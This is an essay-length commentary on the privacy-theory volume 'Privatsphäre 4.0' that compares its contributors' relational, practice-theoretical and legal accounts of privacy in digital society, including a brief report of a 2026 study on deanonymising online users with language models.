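# "Privatsphäre 4.0": Hauke Behrendt and his co-editors on privacy in the digital age

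## The book and its editors' argument for rethinking privacy

*Privatsphäre 4.0* (2019) is a collection of essays on what privacy is, why it is valuable and how it fares in a digital society. J.B. Metzler published it mostly in German, with two of its thirteen chapters in English. Its subtitle calls it a *Neuverortung* (relocation) of the private in the age of digitalization. Four philosophers edited the book. Hauke Behrendt works on social and political philosophy at the University of Stuttgart, and Wulf Loh works on practice theory and privacy at an ethics centre in Tübingen. Tobias Matzner, who also studied computer science, is professor of media, algorithms and society in Paderborn. Catrin Misselhorn is professor of philosophy in Göttingen.

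The first of the book's three parts is about what privacy is. Carsten Ochs, Loh, Matzner and Charles Ess each base their account of it on social relations. The second part is about the value of privacy. Thilo Hagendorff looks for an approach that no longer depends on people controlling information about themselves, Dorota Mokrosinska defends privacy with liberal arguments, and Titus Stahl and Sandra Seubert write from critical theory, the Frankfurt tradition of social criticism. The third part covers applications. Johannes Eichenhofer and Christian Djeffal each write about law, Eva Weber-Guskar about anonymous online comments, Jan-Felix Schrape about big data and Sebastian Ostritsch about computer games. The abstract of *Privatsphäre 4.0* (2019) connects the parts through a suspicion about power, namely that technology companies and state agencies know far more about citizens than citizens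 know about them.

Behrendt has no chapter of his own in the book. His publication list, Universität Stuttgart's *Publikationen*, has two entries for it, one for the editorship and one for the ten-page introduction, which all four editors signed. Nobody has marked who wrote which passage, so the argument belongs to all four jointly. In the chapter *Sozialontologische Bedingungen von Privatheit*, his colleague Loh (2019) thanks him for comments on an earlier version and borrows a distinction from his 2018 book on inclusion at work, between the bare capacity to take in the expectations that come with a social role and the practised ability to live up to them.

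The editors never explain the "4.0" in the title, which would have reminded German readers of "Industrie 4.0", the catchphrase for networked manufacturing. Although the title also uses the word *Privatsphäre*, the editors give it up in their first footnote. They write that it suggests a protected place, while the private also covers decisions and information, which are not in any place. They prefer *Privatheit*, a coinage modeled on the English "privacy".

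### Three kinds of privacy, two theories

That footnote draws on a division that the philosopher Beate Rössler made familiar in German. Rössler (2007), in *The Value of Privacy*, starts from the variety of things people call private, such as a religion, a medical file, a choice of clothes or a flat. On her account, something is private when a person can control access to it and has a right to do so. She distinguishes three kinds of privacy. Informational privacy concerns what others can know about a person. Decisional privacy protects a person's decisions and actions from interference, and here "access" is a metaphor for having a say. Local privacy protects the home. Rössler thinks these three kinds cover every problem of privacy. Loh disagrees about which kinds are fundamental. In an earlier article, he considered a longer list that included physical, mental and associative privacy, and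 concluded that only decisional and informational privacy are fundamental.

Rössler values such control for the sake of autonomy, by which she means choosing how to live, having one's own reasons for the choice and taking responsibility for it. Two of the three kinds of privacy are connected to autonomy fairly directly. People cannot follow a plan of life if others may overrule their decisions, and without a place to withdraw to, they cannot have the intimate relationships in which people learn to be autonomous.

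Informational privacy is a harder case, and Rössler herself raises the objection that secretly watching someone does not stop that person from doing anything. Her reply is that people decide how to behave partly based on what they think others know. A woman out shopping expects passers-by to see her, but she does not expect a hidden camera to make a recording that strangers can replay and analyse elsewhere. If there is one, she acts on a false assumption, and her conduct is to that extent not self-determined, even if she never finds out. The same goes for an employee whose employer has secretly obtained her medical history, since she no longer decides how she presents herself at work. Telling people that they are under observation does not help either, because they then have to adapt to it.

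The editors report that most theories still follow this pattern and value privacy for what it does for autonomy. Their main counter-example is Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity (2010) starts from social contexts such as medicine, school or friendship. Each context has its own norms about who may pass what information to whom, and these norms should still apply when the information is passed on. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer would be a breach, although the information is the same. Nissenbaum took the model from Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), in which different social goods, such as money and office, have different rules of distribution. Behrendt and colleagues count her among the theorists who treat privacy as a value for democratic society as a whole. They also see her work as typical of current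 theory, in which digital technology prompts theorists to look outside liberalism because the established theories prove insufficient.

### How modern privacy arose

The introduction is mostly a history of privacy, which the editors use to argue that if privacy has always changed along with technology and society, its present troubles need not mean that it is ending.

The editors trace privacy in today's sense, as an individual's right and value, to the bourgeois society of eighteenth-century Western Europe. Older societies also had rules about who could enter a room or see a person, but these served rank. When a nobleman rose in the morning, only privileged members of the court could attend, and attendance was a matter of status and politics. Early in the eighteenth century, ordinary people still lived in what historians call the "whole house", where servants, apprentices and journeymen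 worked, ate and celebrated with the couple who headed it and their children. Fifty years later, the new middle class had replaced this household with the family of parents and children only. Professors, grammar-school teachers and officials earned their living elsewhere, so the home became separate from paid work.

Changes in buildings and media helped privacy develop. In older houses, a workshop might become a bedroom at night. Once rooms had fixed uses, a household could keep some of them to itself. Cheap post, especially the English penny post, made letter-writing an ordinary habit, and the secrecy of letters became an early form of privacy. Diaries let people see their own thoughts on paper. The editors think this did much to create the idea of a self-reflecting person who lives by her own reasons, the kind of person whose autonomy Rössler wants to protect.

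The editors' history is a rather tidy sketch. They do not say which of the causes mattered most, and the process ran well beyond the eighteenth century, since Britain got its uniform penny postage rate only in 1840. They follow one main line, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry offers several histories of the concept, starting with Aristotle's contrast of household and city. But their argument depends only on the weaker claim that people set the border between private and public, and that new media have moved it before.

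Their best-known example is the camera. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about press photography and predicted that "what is whispered in the closet shall be proclaimed from the house-tops". They argued that the common law already contained a remedy, the "right to be let alone", and that judges only had to recognise it under its own name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the right was limited from the start and was not meant to stop newspapers from writing about candidates for public office.

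### What the editors think is new

Behrendt and colleagues first distinguish digitalization by its reliance on networks. A smartphone is nearly useless without a connection, so the devices in homes and factories all exchange data. The editors then turn to the kind of data involved. Privacy theory and data protection used to deal with information about persons, but information about communication matters more and more. The editors call such data inherently relational. For example, a phone company's record that one person called another at eleven at night and talked for forty minutes is about both people and belongs to neither alone.

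The editors then describe a change in how organisations process data. The old model was the database, which stores specific pieces of information and returns them on request. With artificial intelligence, they write, organisations treat data as a mixed stock of raw material in which they can find new patterns and correlations with each query.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A health insurer has a table in which one row contains a woman's name, her date of birth and the word "diabetes", because her doctor sent in a bill. A clerk who looks her up sees what someone typed in. The entry is either true or false, and if it is false, she can demand a correction.

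Suppose she has told a supermarket chain nothing about her health, but 100,000 other customers have answered its health survey, and 5,000 of them, or 5 percent, reported diabetes. The chain's software compares the answers with the same people's purchases and finds a combination of goods that 2,000 of them buy. Of these 2,000 people, 800 have diabetes, or 40 percent. The woman's loyalty card shows that she buys the same combination, so the chain gives her a score of 40 percent, eight times the average. Nobody has revealed a secret of hers. Skipping the survey did not help her, and the score would hardly change if one respondent withdrew. She also cannot easily have it corrected, because it is accurate as a statement about the group, even though the 60 percent of its members without diabetes get the same score.

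The supermarket case raises a different problem from the phone record, and the editors somewhat conflate the two when they write that the new processing aggravates the problem of relational data. The phone record belongs, in a sense, to two people, who may disagree about it. In the supermarket case, the problem comes from strangers who each gave away only their own information.

The last item on the editors' list is power. They write that the internet's designers meant it to be plural, but that a few large companies in the United States and China now dominate it, with technical and financial means beyond those of many states. Theories developed around the relation between state and citizen therefore have to address companies as well. They also have to address private individuals, who can reach a huge audience with a cheap device, and the surveillance apparatus that states built after September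 11, 2001.

### How much of it is old

Schrape's chapter gives readers of the book a reason to doubt talk of a rupture. The editors quote him as saying that people readjust the line between private and public with every medium they perceive as new. According to their summary, he traces the problems of big data back through the technical and social arrangements since the 1960s. He had written on similar themes in "Big Data: Informatisierung der Gesellschaft 4.0", an article in the journal issue *Big Data als Theorieersatz*, which Ritschel and Müller (2016) put together. There he divides the spread of computing into four phases: the 1960s and 1970s, the 1980s and 1990s, the 2000s, and the years since 2010, when mass data themselves became the topic. These phases give "4.0" one clear meaning, though the editors do not use it.

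Much of what sounded new in 2019 was decades old. In 1967 the lawyer Arthur Miller warned that everyone's computer dossier would keep growing, and the historian of technology Lewis Mumford feared an invasion of privacy and the destruction of human autonomy. By 1971 the computer pioneer Karl Steinbuch was warning about centralised information systems controlled by a few providers. In 1990 the computer scientist Peter Denning, worried about the volume of data, was already proposing machines that would recognise and predict patterns in it without having to understand what the patterns meant.

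Old warnings show only that people have worried for a long time, and those warnings may have been early and right. Miller was also worried about databases. In a 1971 passage quoted in Schrape's *Technologische Utopien*, he wrote that success in life may depend on "what other people decide to put into our files", but in the supermarket case nobody decided to put diabetes into the woman's file. Denning had the idea of such machines, but the editors describe their everyday use on whole populations, which does look like a change. In the *Einleitung* of a later book, Ochs dismisses the view that digitalization is simply more of the same, calling it a simple thesis that wins attention.

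In his 2016 article, Schrape accepts that some things have changed. He singles out the concentration of private control over data and infrastructure, which he considers unparalleled in the history of media and, at that time, largely unregulated. Google's yearly revenue rose from 1.5 billion dollars in 2003 to 74.9 billion in 2015, and Amazon's from 5.3 to 107 billion. He argues that with mobile devices, the protection of personal data has also passed into private hands. This is the best-supported item on the editors' list, because Schrape agrees with them on it despite his scepticism about novelty.

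### The fight over who gets privacy

The editors' history covers both technology and politics, including political movements that demanded privacy and others that attacked it.

In *A Room of One's Own* (1929), Virginia Woolf protested that men had private rooms and women did not. As the editors read her, she also wanted a different order inside the private sphere. For women and domestic servants, the home had often meant being under someone else's power. Feminists used the slogan "the private is political" to reject the idea that equality and power stop being public questions inside the home. Gay activists drew a similar lesson. The editors mention forced outings and the provocations of the AIDS campaign group ACT UP, both directed against a public that treated social problems as private.

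West Germans demanded more privacy. They protested fiercely against the census planned for 1983, and the Federal Constitutional Court responded by recognizing a right to informational self-determination. The judges reasoned that people lose the freedom to plan and decide if they can no longer tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them" (as translated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Rössler later made a very similar argument. The court gave the right to individuals but also said that a social order in which citizens lack such knowledge would be incompatible with it, so an individual right can evidently have a social justification.

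In their American example, the editors recount how abortion came under a right to private decisions, so that the state would not have to take a side on abortion itself. The Supreme Court had recognised that right in a contraception case in 1965 and extended it to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. In June 2022, three years after the book appeared, the court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and left the matter to the individual states. The ruling fits the editors' general point that the border of the private shifts. This time, however, the private sphere shrank, and no new technology was involved. People whose freedom had depended on privacy lost it when the judges read the word more narrowly. In Europe, according to the encyclopedia, abortion counts as a matter of personal freedom and hardly comes up in theories of privacy.

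### Does privacy theory need more than liberalism?

Behrendt and colleagues conclude that privacy theory benefits from foundations well beyond the liberal thought it came from, and they observe that current work draws on such foundations productively. They call for individualist theories to be revised rather than replaced, writing that these theories can no longer account for relational data *unverändert* (without alteration).

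The editors' own history of privacy suggests that the concept can be repaired extensively. In 1975 James Rachels tied privacy to relationships: people decide how close they are to someone partly by what they let that person know. Jeffrey Reiman thought this made relationships too much like a market, and in 1976 he described privacy as a social ritual through which people gain self-respect and a right to determine their own lives. Both accounts place the individual in society, but the editors say they still keep self-determination at the centre.

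Rössler's account also covers the supermarket case. She defines informational privacy by what others can know about a person, whether or not anyone disclosed it. The woman at the till assumes that the chain knows nothing about her health. If it has a good guess, she is mistaken in the same way as the employee whose doctor talked. The account can handle the phone record without much difficulty too. Rössler asks why people mind when close friends pass on what they know only through the friendship, and she says that social and legal conventions, which vary between cultures, settle what people may expect of each other. So she already has something like Nissenbaum's contexts. The two differ over what makes a convention good. Rössler thinks it has to serve autonomy, and the question becomes pressing when conventions break down, as they do when a company introduces a practice that has no rules yet.

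Individual control fails here. The woman controlled everything she could, but a hundred thousand strangers, each acting within their rights, still produced the score. Pollution is similar, since no single driver's choice explains the smog. In *Personal Data Not Found*, Pohle (2016) describes a harder case, in which Google combines the activities of many people into a generalised person and uses it to make decisions about a user called Alice. Once Google has irreversibly anonymised the data, data protection law does not apply, and Pohle thinks that even Alice's privacy is no longer at stake. He proposes in his subtitle that data protection should turn to decisions about persons. The law would then move away from control over data, but it would still protect Alice, as an individual, against what an organisation does to her. Relational data and inference are therefore evidence against control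 as the means of protection, but not against autonomy as the reason for it.

The feminist objection is more fundamental. If the private sphere has served as an instrument of power, and if the autonomous individual of liberal theory was in practice a man with a household to serve him, then a better definition of informational privacy will not help much. Rössler and Marilyn Friedman have tried to answer this objection from within liberalism, but the editors say the debate over whether liberals can do so, which long predates big data, is undecided. Mokrosinska's chapter, which gives a liberal defence of privacy, shows that the question was open among the book's own contributors.

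The editors' strongest argument from digitalization also concerns power. Liberal theory was never quite as fixed on the state as they suggest, since Rössler wrote in 2007 about insurers, shop owners and hackers. But she called the power to violate informational privacy "egalitarian", meaning that in principle everyone has it over everyone else. Schrape's revenue figures make that hard to maintain. A handful of firms can violate the privacy of millions of people who cannot do the same to them, and a right that each person exercises alone, one consent form at a time, does little to change this. The lawyer Kai von Lewinski makes the same criticism of existing law in an essay summarised in the *Abschlussmagazin Privatheit Digitalisierung*. He argues that data protection law deals with the single processing step and the single person affected, so it can hardly address informational power at all.

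## What privacy is: four accounts based on social relations

The supermarket customer with the diabetes score had done everything an individual can to keep her health private, but it did not help. If privacy is more than an individual's control over her information, a theory of privacy has to explain what else it is. In the first part of *Privatsphäre 4.0*, Carsten Ochs and Wulf Loh each propose a definition. Tobias Matzner and Charles Ess ask what kind of person has a claim to privacy, and both doubt that this person is as independent as she is in older theories.

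### Limiting what others share in

In his chapter for Behrendt and colleagues, Ochs, a sociologist at the University of Kassel, starts from the many things people call private, which range from the body and religious belief to trade secrets and the whole of society as opposed to the state. Some of these overlap. The dispute over abortion, for example, concerns both a woman's body and her decisions. Ochs infers that things are private only in relation to somebody. He sorts these relations by whether the parties have roughly equal power and whether the person whose privacy is at issue has specific others in mind.

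| | Specific others | Unspecific others |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal power | a child and its parents | a user and an internet company |
| Roughly equal power | a person and her neighbour | a person and any passers-by |

When a neighbour asks about someone's religion, that person can reply that it is a private matter. Someone in a ground-floor flat lowers the blinds so that passers-by cannot see in. Teenagers on Facebook write in code so that their parents cannot understand them. The internet company belongs among the unspecific others because its users, though they know its name, rarely know who will handle their data.

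A way of protecting privacy that works in one cell of the table can fail in another. The teenagers' code shuts out their parents, but Facebook still records every message. In *Autonomie und Verantwortung in digitalen Kulturen*, Berger, Deremetz and colleagues (2021) use the contrast between equal and unequal relations to explain the "privacy paradox", the finding that people say they value privacy but disclose a great deal online. Users may want the platform to know nothing about them but still want other users to take part in their lives.

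Ochs calls privacy normatively ambivalent because it can serve opposing purposes. Companies are private relative to the state and use that status to make a profit, while their customers claim privacy against them to keep their communication from being a source of profit. The privacy of the family has protected men's power at home, whereas data protection is meant to stop states and companies from using their superior resources to gain superior knowledge.

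His definition of informational privacy has to cover all this. He defines it as a practice that limits the share some actors, B, have in information about other actors, A, in order to secure for A a room for experience that would otherwise not last. Ochs (2020), a set of conference slides titled *Datenbasierte Sichtbarkeit*, repeats this definition from the chapter. The German word for this room, *Erfahrungsspielraum*, contains *Spielraum*, which means leeway and literally "room to play". Teenagers who try out opinions on each other, for example, have such room only while their parents are not reading. The definition does not require A to do the limiting. A law could do it, or passers-by who politely look away, so the definition also covers cases in which individual control is hopeless.

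Ochs calls the result a "negative" actor-network theory. Actor-network theory is a school of sociology that studies how people and things act together. In Ochs's examples, a wooden door in a shared flat keeps the others out, anyone who comes in anyway may get shouted at, and internet users rely on encryption against the secret services. The door, the shouting and the encryption all serve to prevent unwanted access. He presumably calls the theory "negative" because sociologists of this school usually trace how connections form, while privacy in his sense consists in preventing or cutting them.

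Ochs (2022), in *Soziologie der Privatheit*, builds the definition into a social theory and a history that runs from about 1750 to 2020. He models the project on Jürgen Habermas's study of the public sphere, but approaches the distinction between public and private from the private side. The slides summarise the history. In the eighteenth century, people managed their reputations as members of an estate. The nineteenth-century bourgeois withdrew from society to be an undivided individual. In the twentieth century, people controlled information about themselves because their careers depended on it. Ochs thinks people today need blur to keep their future open, because organisations predict what they will do.

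If Ochs is right, control over information, the core of Rössler's definition, is how people practised privacy in one century. The supermarket customer cannot get that control back, but a rule that kept the chain from predicting her illness would still protect her. Ochs ends the book with a "right to unpredictability". His definition cannot justify this right on its own, because the definition also fits a husband who hides his violence from the neighbours. It covers both good and bad privacy, so the case for protecting privacy has to rest on the value of what people do with their room for experience.

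### Roles and the standing to object

Loh (2018), in *A practice–theoretical account of privacy*, separates the question of what privacy is from the question of why it is valuable. He wants an answer to the first that people can accept whatever they think about the second, and he looks for it in social practices such as shopping or medical treatment. These are repeated, coordinated activities whose rules the participants have mostly absorbed without thinking. Each practice has roles that carry obligations, and some of these obligations concern information, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

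So far this is close to contextual integrity and to a 2013 article by Rössler and Mokrosinska. But anyone who defines privacy by existing roles has to endorse whatever those roles contain. If all employers in an industry read their employees' messages, and everyone regards this as part of the job, it is the norm. This problem is called "practice positivism". Loh, in *Social pathologies of informational privacy*, points out that Nissenbaum started with a presumption in favour of the status quo and had to bring in moral and political values from outside to correct it.

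Loh wants a correction that comes from the practices themselves, and finds it in the concept of standard authority, which he takes from Titus Stahl, another contributor to *Privatsphäre 4.0*. His best illustration is in a chapter for the volume by Berger and colleagues. A train conductor checks the passengers' tickets and also asks why they are travelling. The passengers object, but they treat her as a conductor who has misjudged her job, and she owes them an explanation. If a passenger starts checking tickets, the others tell her that she is not the conductor. They do not treat her behaviour as a mistaken view of the conductor's duties, because she has no standing to interpret that role.

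When people have standard authority, others treat their conduct as a competent attempt to interpret the rules and have to answer their criticism. All participants share this authority equally, even if their roles are very unequal. A judge can do many things that a defendant cannot, but either may object that the other is not behaving properly. Participants may also question the rules themselves. Train passengers, for example, may ask whether trains need conductors. Standard authority does not guarantee that anyone gets her way.

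Everyone whose role is indispensable to a practice has standard authority in it. When a woman enters a church, the congregation may criticise her clothes and she owes them a reply, but she can ignore people walking past outside. Loh calls this freedom to ignore outsiders decisional privacy. With informational privacy, the usual mistake is to leave out someone who has this authority. Cameras on a train add a second practice, surveillance, which could not exist without people to film. The passengers are therefore participants in it, whether or not the railway company regards them as such. On this model, a practice is informationally private if and only if everyone with an indispensable role in the data collection recognises all the others as standard authorities.

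On Loh's account, privacy is an equal say in the rules about information. A patient who tells her doctor everything loses no privacy as long as she can challenge what the doctor does with the answers. In his chapter for Berger and colleagues, Loh even accepts an extreme case in which all participants know everything about each other and nobody disputes the arrangement. He has to say that this group still has privacy, though most people would say it had given its privacy up, perhaps for good reasons. This is a serious problem for a definition that was supposed to capture the ordinary meaning of the word.

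In return he gets a test, which he defends with an account of how practices work. Practices survive and adapt because participants keep correcting one another. If one group's objections never count, its members stop regarding the rules as their own and comply only because they have to. The rules become rigid, and eventually people leave when they can. Loh calls this condition a social pathology, a term from the Frankfurt tradition. In its milder form, the victims know what is happening. For example, passengers complain about the cameras and the railway ridicules them. In the more serious form, they no longer see that things could be different, and say that Google has all their data anyway.

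### The super-skilled performer

In his chapter, *Sozialontologische Bedingungen von Privatheit*, Loh defends this model against an objection he traces to a discussion with Thomas Renkert. Informed consent to data collection requires a great deal of technical and economic knowledge. A company that asks for consent seems to credit its users with this knowledge, and so to treat them as "super-skilled performers", exceptionally competent interpreters of the practice. If so, it recognises them as standard authorities, and by his own test Loh would have nothing to criticise.

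The objection is good because it uses his own criterion against him. He cannot simply reply that most users do not understand the forms, since standard authority is supposed to come from being a participant, not from expertise.

Loh gives his fullest reply in the chapter for Berger and colleagues, where he calls the recognition a pseudo-recognition. Users agree once, but the company keeps collecting their data. They cannot see how the algorithms decide, they seldom understand the terms, and they may not realise that a company can combine supposedly anonymous data to identify people again. Nobody can foresee what a company will do with data that it stores permanently. Many users also have no real choice, because refusing would cut them off from services they need for their social life. The company nevertheless treats the click as approval of the rules and of everyone's role in them.

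Loh borrows a helpful distinction from Behrendt's 2018 book. Behrendt calls the bare capacity "mental" role competence and the practised ability "habitual" role competence.

Almost any adult could learn to judge a privacy policy, but very few have. A company that treats this capacity to learn as a practised skill when it asks for consent credits its users with a competence they lack, and then holds them to it. It would be equally wrong to conclude that users are too ignorant to deserve a say. Loh demands that companies remove artificial barriers until users can actually exercise their authority. Users would settle the general norms, and experts would work out which technical methods satisfy those norms.

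Even so, he needs to say how much understanding is enough. Patients do not understand pharmacology, yet few people would call their doctors' respect for them a pretence. His account of the conductor, who has to answer when a passenger objects, already contains the better test. A doctor can explain why she needs to know about an old illness, and may change her mind. A user faced with an "I agree" box has nobody to argue with. On this reading, the objection fails whatever users know, because a company that never answers them does not recognise them.

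### Persons who depend on others

Ochs and Loh both take the person who wants privacy as given, as actor A or as the holder of a role. Matzner starts with how that person came to be who she is. According to the summary by Behrendt and colleagues, he draws on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt without adopting her well-known views on the private. Arendt equated the distinction between public and private with the Greek distinction between city and household, which is of little use for social media. Matzner instead extends her analysis of how human action depends on conditions to interaction through digital media. Other people help determine who someone is, and he justifies privacy by this dependence.

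Liberals usually begin with a person who can govern herself and protect her from interference. If Matzner is right, she most needs protection where she cannot govern herself, because what others see of her and make of it affects who she can be. The editors mention an example of this, though they do not attribute it to him. Social media researchers call it "context collapse" when audiences that used to be separate end up in one place. A teacher can be strict in class and silly with old friends. She could not be the first without her pupils or the second without her friends. If both groups read the same page, neither can treat her quite as before, even though she may have disclosed nothing false or even secret.

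This kind of argument needs the most support in the step from dependence to a claim. People also depend on others who judge them, and a fraudster's victims have good reason to keep him from presenting himself afresh to the next audience. Dependence explains why exposure can hurt, but determining which exposure is wrong also requires knowing which relationships deserve protection.

Ess, who teaches in Oslo, approaches dependence through cultural difference in "Intercultural Privacy: A Nordic Perspective", one of the two chapters in English. As the editors summarise it, digital communication connects people with different ideas of privacy, so the concept must apply between cultures as well as within them. This casts doubt on the idea of autonomy behind the concept, because a right that presupposes a self-sufficient individual will hardly convince people who think of themselves first as members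 of a family or community. Ess therefore proposes starting from relational autonomy, the view that people become and remain able to direct their own lives through their relationships with others.

The proposal has the advantage of letting someone from an individualist culture keep the idea that people should lead their own lives, and someone from a more communal one keep the idea that nobody does so alone. But it is still a compromise over autonomy, and a community that values obedience above self-direction would reject even the relational version. Loh tries to avoid this problem by leaving the value of privacy out of its definition, so that each culture can supply its own, though it is hard to see how a strictly hierarchical culture could accept the equal say that his account involves.

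### Players under observation

Sebastian Ostritsch's chapter on computer games provides a case for comparing the four accounts. Games allow extensive data collection about players, but, as Behrendt and colleagues summarize the chapter, this surveillance takes place within a practice of make-believe. Games also give people a new way to interact through make-believe, which raises questions about privacy among the players.

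Suppose a woman plays a swindler in an online game and robs other players. The company logs whom she cheats and how long she hesitates. The log is accurate, but it is unclear what it describes. Although the people she deceived had all agreed to a game that allows deception, her hesitation was real.

For Ochs, the other players can hardly harm her by watching, since the swindle depends on them. The harm begins when the company, or an employer who buys the data, gets a share in the information. She may then start to play as if she were being assessed, and so literally lose her room to play. Matzner's starting point also suggests that a profile misdescribes her if it leaves out the people who played along, because she was a swindler only together with them.

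Loh would say that she takes part in two practices, the game and the data collection, and that the game conceals the data collection. He discusses the same pattern with the "like" button, where people believe they are having a social exchange while a company gathers data. He calls this a cognitive distortion. Players may argue about the rules of the game but never about the rules of the data collection, because they are not aware of them.

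The definitions no longer lead to the same conclusion if the company gives players a say over the logging. It might explain the logging, answer every objection and change the rules when enough players ask, and the players might decide to keep the logs because they help to catch cheats. The game would then be private by Loh's test, but it might not be by Ochs's, since people who have freely agreed to observation can still play more cautiously under it. Ess's question would also remain open, because the players may come from countries with very different ideas of what a majority may decide for everyone.

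### When everyone accepts the practice

Defining privacy through social relations raises the question of whether a data practice can still be wrong when nearly everybody accepts it. Ochs can say that such a practice leaves people less room for experience, but he needs a separate reason why they should have more. Loh has the most developed answer, which is that acceptance counts for little if the people who accept a practice had no effective way to question it.

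Loh applies this to a remark by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wrote in 2014 that people expect websites to monitor them and do not seem to mind why. Loh replies that if Floridi is right, users have implicitly accepted that they do not fully count as participants, and their calm is a symptom of a pathology. This reply is powerful but risky. A theorist who reads every complaint as evidence of a pathology, and every absence of complaint as evidence of a worse one, can never be proved wrong. She also overrules the people whose authority she set out to defend. Loh sees the danger and writes that the sociologist's view does not necessarily trump the participants' own.

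Loh's prediction that such practices decay does not settle the matter either, because he concedes that they can last a long time and may look especially stable at first, having become rigid. His diagnosis is therefore compatible with both the continued success of a social network and its collapse. The obstacles he lists are better evidence, because anyone can check whether they exist. They include privacy settings that are hard to find, designs that trick people into the less private option, and platforms without an alternative. Where such obstacles exist, a critic has good grounds for discounting the users' acceptance without claiming to know their minds better than they do.

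The hardest case is a rule that people can debate without obstacles. Norway publishes what its residents earn and pay in tax. Suppose that the residents of such a country have debated the rule openly and most approve of it, but one woman is hiding from a violent former husband and fears that any public record could help him find her. Under Loh's model she may object, and the others owe her a serious answer. If they give one and keep the rule, the practice is not pathological, and Loh has to call it private. Rössler's account gives the woman further grounds to object, because it requires a convention to serve each person's autonomy, however many people like it. Relational autonomy, as Ess understands it, might support the woman too, since she can hardly direct her own life while she fears being found.

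Loh considers a pathology a sufficient but not a necessary reason to criticise a practice. A practice without one can still be unjust or violate someone's autonomy. He leaves those judgements to moral theories, which have to explain what privacy is good for.

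## Whether privacy can still be protected, and what it is for

Moral theories can explain what is wrong with a data practice that everyone accepts only if they identify what people lose by it. In the second and third parts of *Privatsphäre 4.0*, the contributors disagree about this loss. Thilo Hagendorff thinks people have already lost control over their information for good. Others ask who needs privacy, and Sandra Seubert asks whom privacy has harmed.

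### Can people still control information about themselves?

Hagendorff, a media ethicist in Tübingen, finds the wish for individual control over information behind nearly every call for data protection. Without such control, people could hardly manage how they present themselves to an employer, a parent or a friend. In the abstract of his chapter, he argues that people have been losing this control. He writes that, in technical terms, a post-privacy society has long existed and only rudiments of informational privacy are left.

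He argues partly from how information moves, quoting the sociologist David Lyon, who describes how fixed files turned into flows of personal data between hospitals, insurers, credit card companies and marketing firms. He also points to the privacy paradox and to society's broad acceptance of ever more powerful and better connected computers. The 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, seems to support his case. In the volume by Behrendt and colleagues, Ochs notes that some months later Facebook was still the fifth most valuable company in the world and had lost few users, if any.

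Hagendorff therefore recommends ways of using media that protect a person's identity even without privacy. The editors point out that privacy has performed social functions, and that anyone who abandons it must either give these up or find another basis for them. For example, a job applicant who can keep an illness to herself does not have to rely on the employer's fairness. If the employer knows about the illness, a ban on discrimination has to protect her by itself.

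Research on language models has since strengthened the technical part of Hagendorff's claim. In February 2026, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues published *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, in which they tested whether a language model could help match texts by the same person. They used collections for which they already knew the correct matches, such as accounts on the technology forum Hacker News and profiles on the career network LinkedIn. They also split Reddit users' posting histories in two and treated the halves as different people. A language model extracted clues to identity from each text, a search picked out likely matches, and the model then compared the best candidates. In the most successful test, the system found 68 percent of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost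 none. These results support Hagendorff's view of control but raise a problem for his remedy, protecting one's identity. If that means keeping two accounts apart, it no longer works reliably for people who write a lot. It can still work in the sense of preparing for exposure, but that is closer to resignation than to protection.

Still, he moves too quickly from what is technically possible to what people can sensibly demand. Anyone could always steam open a letter, but the secrecy of letters never depended on making that impossible. Rössler's definition of privacy also includes a right to control access, and people can have a right even if others are able to violate it. The question is whether the law can protect privacy when individuals cannot protect it themselves.

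In his chapter, the lawyer Johannes Eichenhofer describes how German and European law protect privacy. According to the editors' summary, he observes a move towards a "subjectivised" privacy, centred on the individual, which has much the same problems as liberal theory's idea of the self-reliant individual. He then examines data ownership, contexts and the protection of trust as ways of rethinking privacy in law. In *e-Privacy*, a later book on European law, Eichenhofer (2021) discusses all three again and places online privacy between self-determination and trust.

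Data ownership would let the supermarket customer sell her data or refuse to. German civil law reserves ownership for physical things, so legislators would have to create a new right. That right would fail in the cases that matter most here. Two people would both own the record of their phone call and might want opposite things done with it. The customer would own her shopping list but not the strangers' survey answers used to produce her score.

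Contextual integrity works well for medical files because the rules about them are older than computers. European data protection law applies a similar idea by requiring organisations to name the purpose for which they collect data and forbidding them to use the data for incompatible purposes. But when a service is new, the company usually states the purposes itself, before any social norms have formed.

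Protecting trust means putting duties on whoever holds the data. Patients do not have to understand a hospital's computer network if the hospital has to keep it secure. The Federal Constitutional Court partly took this approach in 2008, when it recognised a fundamental right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. Protecting trust is the best of the three answers to Hagendorff because it does not require individual control. But it works poorly for inferred information, since the customer never told the supermarket that she has diabetes. The law needs other means to protect such information. In October 2024, for instance, the European Court of Justice held that the data in online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though it is only probable that the customers take the medicines themselves.

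All these rules react to technology that others have built. Christian Djeffal, professor of law, science and technology in Munich, asks how law can move from reacting to technology to shaping it, with artificial intelligence as his example. The term in his title, *status activus technicus*, builds on Georg Jellinek's 1892 classification, which distinguished several kinds of standing that a person has towards the state. She has a negative status when the state must leave her alone, a positive status when she can demand something from it, and an active status when she takes part in forming its will, for example by voting. Peter Häberle later added a procedural version for taking part in administrative decisions. By analogy, the technical version would be a standing to take part in shaping the technology on which one's rights depend.

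Germany's coronavirus app illustrates what this could mean. In the spring of 2020, the government favoured a design that would have stored records of contacts between phones on a central server. Computer scientists and civil rights groups protested, and in April the government switched to a design that kept these records on the phones, so nobody had to trust the ministry with a central list of contacts. Apple's influence was less democratic. It restricted the use of Bluetooth on iPhones in a way that made the central design hard to run, and so shaped the technology at least as much as the citizens did.

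Hagendorff and the two lawyers, Eichenhofer and Djeffal, mostly answer different questions. Hagendorff asks what individuals can control with the technology they have, while the lawyers ask what rules and technology a society should have. Their answers would conflict only if demanding privacy became pointless once individuals lost control. But the app's users had very little control over it, and their contacts still stayed private.

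### Whom does privacy serve?

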